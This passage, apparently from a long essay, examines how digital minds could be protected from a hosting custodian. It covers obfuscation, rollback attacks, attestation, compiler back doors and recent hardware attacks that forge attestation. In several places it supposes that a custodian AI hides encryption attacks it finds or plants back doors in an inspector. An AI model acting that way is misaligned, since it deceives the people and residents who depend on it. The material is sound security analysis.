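- P, the passive boundary, is what the world mainly controls and uses to affect her, such as the messages she receives.
- E, the environment, is everything else.

Two quantities then measure how badly the boundary leaks. With V′, A′, P′ and E′ for the same parts one moment later,

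infiltration = Agg I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = Agg I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

The conditional mutual information I(X ; Y | Z) measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. It equals H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z), where H is entropy. Agg combines the values for all moments into one number, such as their average or maximum.

If Ben can change Ada's memory without sending her anything, then knowing what Ben is doing helps predict her next thoughts, even for someone who knows everything about her present state. Infiltration is then above zero, which corresponds to a failure of integrity. If Ben can read her memory directly, her thoughts affect the world by a route other than her actions. Exfiltration is then above zero, which corresponds to a failure of confidentiality. Zero infiltration has the same form as McLean's 1990 Flow Model, in which knowing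 the secret history must not improve anyone's prediction of what the public sees next.

Critch's version has the advantage of measuring leaks in bits, so a boundary can count as nearly intact. But the result depends on how likely each history is. If Ben could rewrite Ada's mind at any moment but is certain never to do so, infiltration is zero. Non-interference covers every possible history, including those in which he does, so it would count his power as a violation. Non-interference would therefore be more useful to a resident worried about a custodian's unused powers.

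Critch further requires the interior and boundary together to make decisions that keep the whole arrangement going. A decision rule is a function that takes V, A and P and gives the probabilities of V′ and A′. If some rule predicts Ada well over a period, her boundary must have been fairly intact during it, because the rule does not take E as an input. Critch also uses decision rules to distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. Two single-celled organisms may open their membranes to exchange DNA. If each opens according to its own decision rule, information crosses both boundaries without violating either.

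Statisticians call a set of variables that separates one part of a system from the rest in this way a Markov blanket. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Understanding Trust*, argued that agents' boundaries cannot be Markov blankets, and credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat. In a diagram of the physical world with a node for each place at each time, a Markov blanket is a fixed set of nodes. But an agent that reacts to what it sees might go left or right, so no fixed set of places always surrounds the agent and nothing else. A different diagram could include a node labelled "the agent", but whoever drew it would first have to find the agent.

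One reply was that a variable can describe something that moves, such as "the temperature of Ada's skin", rather than a place. Demski accepted this and withdrew the objection, but pointed out that variables defined in this way may no longer fit into a diagram of causes and effects, and Critch needs causes and effects to tell inputs from outputs. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* reports that three other alignment researchers had disagreed with an earlier form of the criticism.

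On a custodian's machine the problem is less serious, because the kernel keeps a record of which memory belongs to Ada. But the kernel would protect the wrong boundary if her partition didn't match her mind, for example because she kept part of her memory in a service that runs elsewhere, or because the partition also contained a second mind that she had created.

Infiltration does not detect manipulation. Suppose Ben tells Ada a lie and she gives him her savings. The lie reached her through P, where the world is supposed to affect her, and her next thoughts followed from what she had perceived and already believed. Infiltration stays at zero, just as it would if he had told her the truth. Non-interference does not detect the manipulation either, because the policy allowed Ben to write to her.

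Decision rules come closer to capturing it. We might call a message manipulative if Ada's old rule no longer predicts her after she has read it. But a good teacher or a great novel could have the same effect. The test would also miss most swindles, because an accurate rule for a trusting person already includes how they respond to a convincing lie. Critch says that a rule's fit measures how well it predicts a system, not how well the system decides. By this standard, Ada's gift to Ben looks like the exchange of DNA, a crossing that both sides chose.

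Demski would like a mathematical definition of "trying not to violate another agent's boundary", and sees no fundamental reason one couldn't exist. Such a definition would depend on what Ben was trying to do, which seems closer to what people mean by manipulation. But a kernel has no access to Ben's aims, and can only limit what Ada can give away. For example, the policy could require a friend's agreement before she makes a large gift, just as Alhindi's office requires two agents to make a payment. Ben would then have to fool two people, but the friend could also block gifts that Ada really wanted to make.

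## Can a resident be protected from the custodian itself?

The seL4 proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware, but a custodian that holds the machines could bypass the kernel by reading the memory chips directly. Residents could avoid this by owning the machines they run on. A commenter on Paul Christiano's 2021 essay *Secure homes for digital people* asks why digital people wouldn't do that, and a reply calls it "plan A". The reply adds that most of them would probably live packed closely together so they could talk at a reasonable speed, and would therefore depend on somebody else's infrastructure.

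Cryptography can help protect residents from the custodian, because it can protect information even on a computer that an enemy owns. Encrypting a stored mind is easy, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt the mind to run it, and the computer's owner can then read it.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting them. In a simple version, the encryption of a bit m (0 or 1) is a pair of numbers (a, b) with

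b = a × s + e + m × q/2 (mod q)

- s is the secret key.
- a is a random number, chosen afresh for each bit.
- e is a small random error.
- q is a fixed public number, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q.

Anyone who knows s can calculate b − a × s. The result is close to q/2 if m is 1, and close to 0 or q if m is 0.

Let q be 100 and Ada's key s be 7. She encrypts a 1 with a = 23 and e = 2, which gives (23, 13), and another 1 with a = 41 and e = −1, which gives (41, 36). Without the key, the custodian can add the two pairs to get (64, 49). When Ada decrypts this, she gets 49 − 64 × 7 = −399, which leaves 1 after division by 100. This is close to 0, so the answer is 0. The custodian has computed whether her two bits differ without learning either bit or the answer.

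This toy version is easy to break because there are only 100 possible keys to try. Real schemes use hundreds of secret numbers or more, and can also multiply encrypted bits, which is enough to carry out any computation. The errors grow with each operation, so the computer has to refresh the encrypted data before they become too large for the message to be decrypted correctly, which is slow. Security rests on the learning with errors (LWE) assumption that nobody can efficiently find the key from many such pairs, though anyone could find it with school algebra if the pairs had no errors.

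Homomorphic encryption hides the data but not the program, so the custodian would know that it was simulating a brain but not what the brain was thinking. The custodian could still run a different calculation on Ada's encrypted thoughts, so encryption alone does not protect her integrity. Her replies to Ben would come out encrypted, and someone would need her key to read them. If she gave the key to a friend outside, the friend could read her whole mind. If she kept it inside her encrypted mind, she could not use it to send a readable reply, because everything that leaves the computation is still encrypted.

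### Hiding a program

Obfuscation fills that gap by turning a program into an unreadable version that still works. The obfuscated program can contain and use a key without revealing it. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* quotes Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describing the technique as "hiding the code, not the data".

Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal nothing beyond what people could learn by trying inputs and looking at the outputs. In 2001, researchers proved that no method can do this for every program. Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues (2017), in *HOP*, get round the result with secure hardware, but most cryptographers who work with software alone have settled for a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. Let C₀ and C₁ be programs of the same size that give the same output on every input. For every efficient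 test D that tries to tell their obfuscated versions apart, iO requires that

| Pr[D(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(C₁)) = 1] | ≤ a negligible amount

If Ada's program contains a diary that never affects any output, some program of the same size without the diary behaves identically. Nobody can tell the two apart after obfuscation, so the diary is safe. If the program prints the diary on request, obfuscation can't protect it. Ada's memories fall between these cases, because they influence what she says but an observer can't simply read them from her words. iO does not automatically protect such secrets, so cryptographers need a further argument for each design.

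A 2013 proposal, as Quanta Magazine (2020) describes it, split a program into something like jigsaw pieces and garbled each one so that the garbling cancelled out only when the pieces fitted together. It and other early proposals rested on heuristics or on new, little-tested assumptions. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai proved in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* that iO exists if strong forms of four older assumptions hold. The University of Washington's Allen School (2020) lists them:

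- Learning with errors, which homomorphic encryption also uses.
- Learning parity with noise over large fields, a similar problem in which most of the equations are exact and a few are completely wrong.
- An assumption about certain pairs of mathematical groups, that when three numbers are hidden in one of them, nobody can tell whether the third is the product of the other two.
- The existence of a very simple generator that stretches a short random string into a longer one that still looks random.

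*Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) notes that these constructions are not safe against quantum computers. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) say the main open question in the field is whether a quantum-safe version exists. All current candidates based on lattices, the mathematics behind LWE, need new assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken.

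### Christiano's secure home

*Secure homes for digital people* combines these tools to protect a mind whose code an adversary already has. A comment on the essay describes it as "a fun cryptography problem" and not a serious proposal, but it is unusually specific about what a resident could keep. To set up such a home for Ada:

1. Someone writes a simple virtual home in which she controls what she sees and hears, decides how messages reach her, and can pause herself for as long as she likes. She also has private storage and computers that she can use for encrypted conversations.
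2. They obfuscate Ada and the home together, as one program.
3. They give out the obfuscated program and destroy every unprotected copy of her.

Obfuscation works on circuits, which take an input, produce an output and stop, whereas Ada has to keep running. Christiano therefore describes her life as a series of steps. If S[t] is the state of Ada and her home at step t, a fixed circuit C calculates

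(S[t+1], output[t]) = C(S[t], input[t])

The host never receives C or S[t] in readable form. It receives an encrypted and signed version of the state, plus an obfuscated program called the controller, which contains C and a secret key. When a letter from Ben arrives, the host gives the controller the letter and the latest sealed state. The controller then does the following:

1. It checks the signature on the sealed state.
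2. It decrypts the state.
3. It applies C to the state and Ben's letter, which produces Ada's next state and her reply.
4. It encrypts and signs the new state.
5. It hands the new sealed state and the reply to the host.

If the custodian changes the sealed state, the signature check fails and Ada does not run. Because the custodian can't read the controller, deleting step 1 from it would leave a program that doesn't work. Christiano concludes that a malicious host could only run several copies of her, go back to old snapshots or end her life early. The home has no security proof like seL4's, because he left the security analysis as an exercise for the reader, which he joked is especially hazardous in cryptography.

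### What the home would cost

Christiano guessed that obfuscation slows a program down by something more like ten billion times than ten times. The furnishings hardly matter, because a home could use terabytes of memory before it added much to the cost of simulating a human-like mind. The expense comes from sealing the mind itself, and he suggests three ways to reduce it:

- The host could run most of the simulation under homomorphic encryption and obfuscate only a small controller that checks and decrypts the results. He guessed that homomorphic encryption would eventually slow the work by a factor of 100 to 1,000.
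- The host could do the work in the ordinary way and give the controller a short proof that it had done it correctly. He could imagine a cost closer to 2 times than 100 times. This protects integrity but not secrecy, so the data have to be hidden already.
- The method could hide only the state of the brain, since it hardly matters if the host knows that the program is a brain simulation. He would not have been surprised if this cost only a factor of 2.

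The table shows how long one day of Ada's life would take on a machine that could otherwise run her at normal speed.

| Slowdown | Christiano's estimate for | Time needed for one day of life |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | the whole home, if the savings work very well | 2 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | homomorphic encryption | 100 days to 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | the whole home, if they work badly | 27 years |
| 10 billion | obfuscating everything | 27 million years |

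He expected the price to remain too high for most digital people, and hoped that they could feel secure for other reasons.

Since then, researchers have come closer to the design with a small controller. *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) describes a single obfuscated circuit that would work with homomorphic encryption and short proofs to run any private program on Ethereum. The circuit needs to be obfuscated only once, whatever the programs are, and several parties can share the work. It stays secure if at least one of them is honest. Several parts are still missing, including a practical way to verify homomorphic computations.

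Obfuscation itself is still extremely slow. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) estimate that their method makes one major step at least 2¹¹⁸ (more than 10³⁵) times faster, but they still call iO "far from practical" because another step now takes nearly all the time. According to Unchained, Buterin wrote in June 2026 that cautiously designed schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. The Ethereum research group PSE scheduled the obfuscation of a program with at least 64 bits of input, enough for eight letters of plain text, for the third quarter of 2026. It described this as the first practical iO for anything larger than a lookup table.

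No known law requires so much overhead. In *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, Lu, Mazor and colleagues proved under a very mild assumption that a secure and efficient method must add at least roughly s/log s gates to a circuit of s gates. For a circuit with a billion billion gates, this minimum increase could be as little as a few per cent, so the result doesn't rule out even Christiano's most hopeful estimate.

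### Why a sealed mind can still be rewound

The custodian can't read the sealed state, but it can copy it. Suppose it saves the state on Monday, lets Ada live until Friday, and then gives Monday's state to the controller with a different letter. The signature is genuine, so the controller continues from Monday. It can't detect the rollback, because its output depends only on the state and the letter, and neither contains any trace of the days in between. A diary or counter inside the home wouldn't help, because the custodian would restore that to Monday's version too. The custodian can also run two copies of the state at once in the same way.

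Any protection has to depend on something outside the data the host can copy. Buterin makes the same point about obfuscation in general and suggests that blockchains could provide that outside element, because thousands of computers agree on one shared record that no single host can roll back.

Rewinding would make Ada very easy to manipulate. Suppose she is so careful that a skilled attacker has only a one-in-a-million chance of getting a secret out of her in one conversation. If the attacker can rewind her and try a new approach each time, the chance of at least one success after n independent attempts is

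1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after a million attempts and 99.995% after ten million. Ada would remember only the last attempt. Bostrom and Shulman add that attackers could use one copy of a mind to find its psychological weaknesses, then exploit them in every other copy.

### Three ways to keep one timeline

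Christiano's first remedy is a small, tamper-resistant device that Ada trusts, which holds a secret key and a counter that only goes up. For each input x sent to her, the device signs the pair (x, k), where k is the current count, and then increases the count by one. Her controller accepts an input only if it comes with a signature for the right step. If the custodian restores Monday's state, the controller requires a signature with Monday's count, but the device's count is now higher, and it will not sign a different letter with the old number. Ada can still allow a copy of herself by naming a second device for the copy to use. A trusted person elsewhere could replace the device, but this would delay each new input.

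The second remedy uses a simpler device that holds two secrets and can reveal either one but never both. A trusted manufacturer gives each device a serial number n and two signatures, one for (n, 0) and one for (n, 1). Ada always has a list of 100 unused devices for her next step.

1. The host gives her controller an input and the serial numbers of 100 new devices for the step after that.
2. The controller runs these through a hash function, which turns any data into a short string that looks random. Here the string has 100 bits.
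3. For each bit of the string, the host asks the matching device on the current list for its first secret if the bit is 0 and its second if the bit is 1.
4. The controller checks all 100 signatures and then lets Ada continue.

If the custodian rewinds her and tries another letter, the hash function produces another string. With four devices, the strings might be 0110 and 0010. The second device would then have to reveal both its secrets, which it can't do. The custodian could cheat if it found two inputs that produce the same string. For strings of 100 bits, finding such a pair takes about 2⁵⁰ attempts, which is within reach of large computers, so a real system would need more than 100 devices per step. Even 100 per step, at one step a minute, would use up more than 50 million devices a year.

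The first two remedies require trust in whoever made the hardware. The third would rely on physics instead. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* explains that an unknown quantum state can't be perfectly copied. A quantum secret could therefore exist in only one copy. Christiano imagines a small quantum computer next to the home, holding a combination of two values that a mathematical function maps to the same result. The computer can measure the combination to get one value, but it can't find both. Before each step, the controller would make the quantum computer irreversibly change its secret and prove that it had.

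Christiano said this idea was on "much sketchier ground" than the others, though he gave it at least an 85% chance of working after further research. It would protect Ada only once she had set it up, so anyone with an earlier copy of her could make many copies and set it up separately for each. It would also fail against a quantum computer large enough to run the whole home, which Christiano expected to exist eventually.

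Cryptographers have since designed something similar in theory, called a one-shot signature. It uses a quantum key that can sign only one message, because signing destroys the key. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the idea dates from 2020, but its first security proof had a serious flaw and nobody had a concrete construction until 2025. The paper also notes that quantum keys let everyone except the signer use ordinary computers, while enforcing the limit without them takes some form of global agreement, such as a blockchain. The signature does much the same job as Christiano's device with two secrets, since nobody can produce two valid signatures from one key.

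Muraleedharan and colleagues designed the quantum circuits in detail but left out the obfuscation that makes them secure, because it still requires too much computation. They also assume that a trusted party sets up the system. If quantum computers become good enough for this remedy, some might also be able to break the best-founded kind of obfuscation, and with it the home that the remedy is meant to protect. Residents would then need quantum-safe obfuscation, which may not exist.

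A commenter on Christiano's essay suggests a remedy that needs no special hardware. Ada could regularly post a fingerprint of her state to a public blockchain and refuse to continue until she saw many new entries after it. If she found too many posts in her own name, she would know that other copies of her existed and could stop. The custodian could show her a fake chain, but extending it would take a lot of computing power.

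Even a perfect counter doesn't stop the custodian from making Ada repeat an hour exactly. The custodian only has to save the sealed state, the inputs and their signatures, and feed them to the controller again. Another commenter points this out for the first remedy and thinks it probably applies to the second. The custodian learns nothing new from the repetition, because Ada does exactly what she did before. But Bostrom and Shulman tentatively hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. If so, a cruel host could add to her suffering by replaying her worst hour as often as it liked.

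### Secrecy for centuries

If the cryptography holds and the home has no bugs, the custodian can't read or alter Ada's thoughts. But a host can send the home trillions of malicious messages in search of one that makes it reveal her code. Christiano thought that, with present-day software engineering, such an attack would defeat all but the simplest homes. The proof methods behind seL4 could help, because engineers can verify a program like a small home, and they would not have to verify Ada.

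The encryption has to last as long as Ada's secrets do. The custodian can keep every sealed state it has ever handled, and if someone breaks the encryption in 200 years, the custodian can read them all. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* calls this "harvest-now-decrypt-later" and notes that many people believe intelligence agencies already do it. Ada could move to stronger encryption, but this would not protect the states the custodian had already kept.

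A custodian might also be much better at breaking encryption than the people who designed the resident's. In late November 2026, Anthropic published four papers with results that an internal version of its Claude model had found about lattice-based encryption. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack two current encryption standards, though the attacks would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of this kind of encryption. These results are reassuring for now, but residents would be relying on problems that nobody has proved to be hard, and the custodian might not publish any attacks it finds.

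The custodian could also learn about Ada without breaking any of her protections. One commenter suggests that an attacker could train an AI model on everything she says and use it to predict how she would react if rewound. Bostrom and Shulman imagine an AI that violates someone's privacy just by thinking, because it builds an accurate model of their inner thoughts from their public behaviour. Ada could protect herself by saying less, or by having software rephrase her words to remove personal patterns, but either would make it harder for her to form lasting friendships.

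### No code can keep a resident running

Cryptography limits what the custodian can learn or produce from the data it holds. A custodian that switches off the machine stays within those limits, because it learns and produces nothing. So no cryptographic scheme can force the custodian to run Ada, or to run her at a reasonable speed. Christiano's home can negotiate for resources, but if the custodian refuses, it can only adapt or pause.

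The more strictly Ada forbids copying, the easier she is to kill, because the backups that protect ordinary data conflict with keeping her to a single timeline. The controller treats starting her from last year's backup on a new machine the same as rewinding her by a year. A commenter explains that the counter would allow it only if the new host also had every input since the backup, with its signature, and used them to bring her up to date. A custodian that wanted her gone would be unlikely to hand over those inputs. Ada could make an exception for cases in which several trusted parties confirm that the main copy is lost, but she would then lose everything since the backup and would have to trust those parties not to rewind her for other reasons.

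The same commenter proposes an outside agency that would regularly check that hosts were running everyone in their care, and would punish those that weren't. This might work against a company with a government above it. If there is one dominant custodian, it is hard to see who could punish it.

Cryptography also can't protect a resident if an unprotected copy exists elsewhere. The last step in setting up the home is to destroy all such copies, and Christiano writes only that this will "hopefully" happen. Someone who has deleted a file can't prove that no other copy exists. An uploaded person would be fairly well protected if friends did the scanning and sealed the result before sending it to the custodian. An artificial agent that the custodian had trained would be much less protected, because the custodian had the agent's code in readable form from the beginning.

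### Alone in a safe house

A hostile host controls every message into or out of a sealed home. One commenter objects that a resident who has to retreat there is in solitary confinement. A reply points out that two people in separate homes could have a call that felt like sitting in the same room, and could use their private keys to make sure nobody was listening in or impersonating them. But the host carries the call and can cut it off. If it did, Ada could only keep herself busy, or pause and hope someone would wake her.

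The resident could try to bring others into her sealed home. A guest who moved in unprotected would be at her mercy, just as she would be at the custodian's without the seal. The guest could have a second sealed home inside hers, but the slowdowns would multiply. If each layer made the work 100 times slower, the guest would run 10,000 times slower. She could also create companions, perhaps from a modified copy of herself, but she would still be a prisoner.

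The best reply to the objection is that a host can't easily force Ada to work if the home stops it from reading, altering or rewinding her, so a criminal who wanted slaves would have little reason to run her. The objector accepts this but notes that such a host would have no reason to keep her alive either. Another commenter asks whether life under complete slavery, including torture and the repeated deletion of copies, would be better than death, and suggests that anyone who thought so could choose not to use the protection. That choice may be harder than the commenter suggests, because Ada would have to make it before she knew what kind of host she would get.

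### Talking a resident out of her secrets

An attacker who can't break into the home might persuade Ada to open it. Christiano accepts that he might be talked into giving out his own code, and considers building the home so that its owner can't inspect their own code. This would stop Ada from giving her code away, but she would also lose some control over her own mind. Christiano thinks enough persuasion would probably get her into trouble anyway, especially if the attacker could rewind her and try again. A counter makes persuasion much harder because it limits the attacker to one attempt at each conversation.

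Bostrom and Shulman list other defences. A guardian AI could examine arguments before a person hears them, and an earlier saved state of a mind could judge and veto later changes to that mind. An earlier Ada might well notice that the present one had fallen under somebody's influence. But this defence would require Ada to let someone run an old copy of her, which the counter prevents. She could permit it in advance for this one purpose, if she trusted whoever decided when the purpose applied.

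### What a sealed home can hide

A sealed home, like Yudkowsky's torturing polis, also protects an owner who does terrible things inside it. If the home is secure and well made, nobody outside could find out that there was anyone to rescue. Bostrom and Shulman, who call abuse within an AI's own thoughts "mind crime", warn that cryptography could make some things easier to hide in a digital world.

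This follows from the definition of iO. If two homes are the same size and give the same replies to every message, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart, even if one contains a tortured captive and the other does not. An obfuscation method that let the custodian detect the captive would not meet the definition, and might also let the custodian detect other things about innocent owners.

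Anyone who wants to inspect such homes must therefore arrange it before they are sealed. The custodian could refuse to run any home that did not contain an inspector, perhaps like Bostrom and Shulman's digital mind that reports crimes and forgets everything else. They suggest publishing the inspector's code so that everyone could check it. Residents would still have good reason to worry, because the inspector would have full access to every home, and the custodian might hide a back door in its code that they were not clever enough to find.

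Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with "treaty bots", AIs that enforce agreements between parties who distrust each other. They suggest that the less capable side design the bot and the more capable side examine and accept it. Similarly, the residents could write the inspector, and the custodian could check that it would report abuse. This fails if the residents can't build a good enough inspector. Recognising a suffering mind inside an unfamiliar program may be very difficult, and an owner who wanted to hide one would completely control how it looked.

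## Can a resident check that the protection is real?

A custodian could publish a correct proof about a kernel, let every resident check it, and then run a different kernel. Ada therefore has three separate claims to check before she can rely on the theorem: the proof is correct, the kernel it describes is the one running on her machine, and the machine behaves as the theorem assumes.

| Claim | Evidence Ada could get | Who could forge it |
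|---|---|---|
| The proof is valid | The proof itself, run through a checker she trusts | Whoever supplied the checker, or controls the computer it runs on |
| The running software is what was proved | A statement, signed by the chip, about the software it loaded | The chip's maker, anyone who has the chip's key, or whoever compiled the software |
| The hardware matches the model | The maker's certificate, the published design, tests and inspections | The maker, the factory, or anyone who has handled the machine since |

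The first claim is the easiest to check, because a copy of a proof is as good as the original. Ada's friends can run copies through different checkers on their own computers, and the custodian would have to corrupt every checker to fool them. They also have to read the theorem and decide whether it is the one Ada needs.

The other two claims concern a particular machine at a particular time, so somebody has to get evidence from that machine. Tests are weak evidence for the third claim, since a doctored chip can behave perfectly until it receives a secret signal.

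### From a key in the chip to a verdict

The usual evidence for the second claim is attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software running on it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's standards body, names three roles in its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. An "attester" produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" appraises that evidence, and a "relying party" uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. Here the attester is the custodian's machine, and the relying party could be a friend who holds the key to Ada's encrypted mind and will release the key only to a safe machine.

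Attestation relies on digital signatures. Only someone with the private key can sign a statement, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Manufacturers' designs differ in detail, but a typical check goes like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a private key k in the chip, where ordinary software can't read it, and issues a certificate that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
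2. When the machine starts, the chip runs the kernel and its configuration through a hash function. The result m, called the measurement, is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes.
3. The verifier sends the machine a new random number n.
4. The chip replies with m, n, the version v of its own built-in software, and the signature Sign(k; m, n, v).
5. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, which show that the statement came from a genuine chip. It also checks that n is the number it has just sent, so the custodian can't reuse an old statement, that v has no known flaws, and that m is the fingerprint of the verified kernel.
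6. If everything matches, Ada's friend sends the key to the machine over an encrypted connection.

The measurement m has to include the configuration. Otherwise it would be the same for a machine that gives nobody access to Ada's memory and one that gives the custodian full access, since both run the same kernel.

### Where the expected fingerprint comes from

Engineers usually prove things about source code, but m is the fingerprint of a binary. For seL4 on one 32-bit Arm board, a separate check shows that the binary matches the source. On other processors, the residents have to trust that the compiler translated the source correctly.

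Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* describes a malicious compiler that can insert a back door that appears in no source code, so reading the source is not enough to rule one out. Rebuilding the compiler from clean source doesn't help if people use the existing compiler to do it, because it puts the back door into the new one. Thompson added that the same trick could work at a lower level, even in the processor's microcode, where it would be even harder to find. A proof checker is also a compiled program, so the problem affects the first claim too.

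David A. Wheeler published an answer, diverse double-compiling, in 2005 and proved in a 2009 dissertation that it works under stated assumptions. Let A be the suspect compiler's binary and s its source code. The method needs a second compiler, T, of unrelated origin.

1. Compile s with T. The result, B₁, has different bits from A, because T chooses different instructions, but it should do the same job.
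2. Compile s again, this time with B₁. Call the result B₂.
3. Compare B₂ with A, bit by bit.

Suppose A does what s specifies and was made by compiling s with an earlier copy of itself. Then A and B₂ were both made by compiling s with a compiler that follows s, so they should be identical. If A contains a back door that only its own descendants inherit, B₂ lacks it and the comparison fails. An innocent difference, such as a date stamped into the file, can also make the comparison fail, so the compiler has to give the same output every time it compiles s.

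Wheeler applied the method to several compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that had been deliberately corrupted. The test requires little more than two compilations. T can be slow and produce poor code, as long as it doesn't contain a back door aimed at s, and people who are unsure can repeat the test with other compilers. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, which may still contain a back door, visible to anyone who reads the code.

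An unrelated compiler might be hard to find under a dominant custodian. The residents' friends could keep one written before the custodian existed, along with an old computer to run it on. If the comparison program ran on the custodian's own machines, it might report a match even if the files differed.

### What secure processors add

A custodian that passes the attestation check can still read Ada's memory chips directly. Secure processors try to prevent this by encrypting everything they store in memory, with keys that never leave the processor. Ozga, Valdez and colleagues (2023) describe Intel's version, TDX, which runs virtual machines with encrypted memory and processor state, protects their integrity and provides attestation. TDX is designed on the assumption that the owner of the host computer may be hostile. An older Intel design, SGX, protects parts of single programs. Intel is phasing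 it out in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

The industry calls this confidential computing. Unlike homomorphic encryption, it decrypts the data inside the processor and processes it normally. This makes it fast, but anyone who can get inside the chip can read Ada's thoughts.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, May 2026) surveys what the technology can do for AI agents, probably the closest existing thing to artificial residents. On Nvidia's H100 graphics processors, protection reduces throughput by only 4–8%, whereas purely cryptographic methods slow the work down by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The measurements mostly cover models of up to 70 billion parameters, and there is little data on many agents sharing the same hardware.

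Most of the research is about protecting a single request to a model, and much less is about protecting an agent that remembers things and deals with other agents. Forough and colleagues compared seven systems against nine security goals. Only one system directly protected the confidentiality of an agent's memory. None fully addressed side channels or freshness, the assurance that a message or saved state is current and not an old one replayed. No deployed system protected the databases where agents keep their long-term memories.

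Several of the survey's other findings would matter to Ada:

- The host can return a protected virtual machine to an earlier snapshot unless designers add a further mechanism. Attestation therefore doesn't stop rewinding.
- The host can slow the virtual machine down or refuse to run it.
- Attestation usually involves one verifier and one machine. If Ada's friend has checked machine A, and A has checked machine B, nobody has a complete method for working out what the friend may conclude about B. A mind spread over several machines would need one.
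- If someone corrupts a model before its first measurement, it passes attestation like any other. An honest-looking measurement is also no evidence that an agent's goals are good, so attesting the custodian itself would not show that it was friendly.

Forough and colleagues conclude that some of the parts are mature enough for limited uses, but that no established framework combines them to protect a whole agent. They also cite a 2025 industry survey in which 18% of organisations were using confidential computing in production and another 57% were testing it.

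### The record of secure processors

All of this assumes that the processor behaves as its maker specifies. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly showed that someone with physical access to the machine, which a custodian always has, can break that assumption.

In October 2025, The Hacker News reported that an attack called Battering RAM, which needs limited physical access, let researchers read protected data on Intel systems and insert back doors on AMD ones. It worked only on computers with an older type of memory. Later that month, another team announced TEE.fail, which worked on the newer type. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the team forged attestation evidence containing nonsensical measurements, and it still passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust. SecurityWeek reports that the team also broke attestation for Nvidia's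 graphics processors, which depends on the main processor's protected virtual machines.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports research from September 2026 showing that attackers who controlled a server's software and had brief access to the machine could defeat Intel's and AMD's current protections with equipment that cost less than $200. On Intel TDX, the researchers read a protected machine's private memory without leaving a trace. They could also make a virtual machine they controlled pass attestation as a trusted one.

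Some attacks do not require physical access. Tom's Hardware reports another 2026 attack, on AMD processors, that used only software and worked every time. It let a malicious host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports.

The manufacturers say their products don't promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. Intel states in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research does not change this, and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix. Intel, AMD and Arm had all given the same answer about Battering RAM. Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what this technology is supposed to withstand.

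The manufacturers' position is easier to defend for an ordinary cloud company. Its buildings are locked, few employees can reach the servers, and a company caught opening its customers' machines would lose those customers and might be prosecuted. A dominant custodian might have none of these safeguards.

Better hardware is possible. AMD has released fixes for a different physical attack, even though its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that attack as outside the promised protection. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant chips designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. These chips belong to a family for specialised devices, not to the server processors in the attacks above. They might make an attack considerably harder, but a custodian could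 have centuries to try to break into a chip that holds the key to somebody's mind.

Genuine evidence from an undamaged chip can also mislead. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the encrypted connections used with attestation. A client could verify a legitimate server but send its data to a malicious one, because the evidence describes software and doesn't establish which machine is at the other end. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. A custodian might therefore keep one legitimate machine to answer verifiers' questions and run Ada on another.

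### Evidence shown to Ada herself

So far the verifier has been someone outside the machine. Ada may want to check for herself from inside it, but she faces a more basic difficulty if the custodian controls both what she perceives and the computation that makes up her mind.

1. Everything Ada learns about the machine reaches her through the custodian.
2. The custodian can produce any input, including exactly what she would receive if she were protected.
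3. What she concludes depends only on the state of her mind and on her inputs.
4. A protected Ada and an unprotected Ada who start in the same state and receive the same inputs will therefore reach the same conclusion.
5. So no check that Ada carries out can tell her which of the two she is.

Non-interference works against the resident here, because whether the protection is real has no effect on what she can observe. More simply, the custodian controls the computation, so it can let her run an honest check and then change the result in her memory from "failed" to "passed".

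The argument doesn't show that Ada is unprotected, only that perfect-looking evidence should leave her opinion where it was. If she was 70% confident in the custodian beforehand, she should still be 70% confident afterwards, provided a dishonest custodian would certainly have shown her the same thing. If she thinks a dishonest one would slip up 20% of the time, flawless evidence should raise her confidence to

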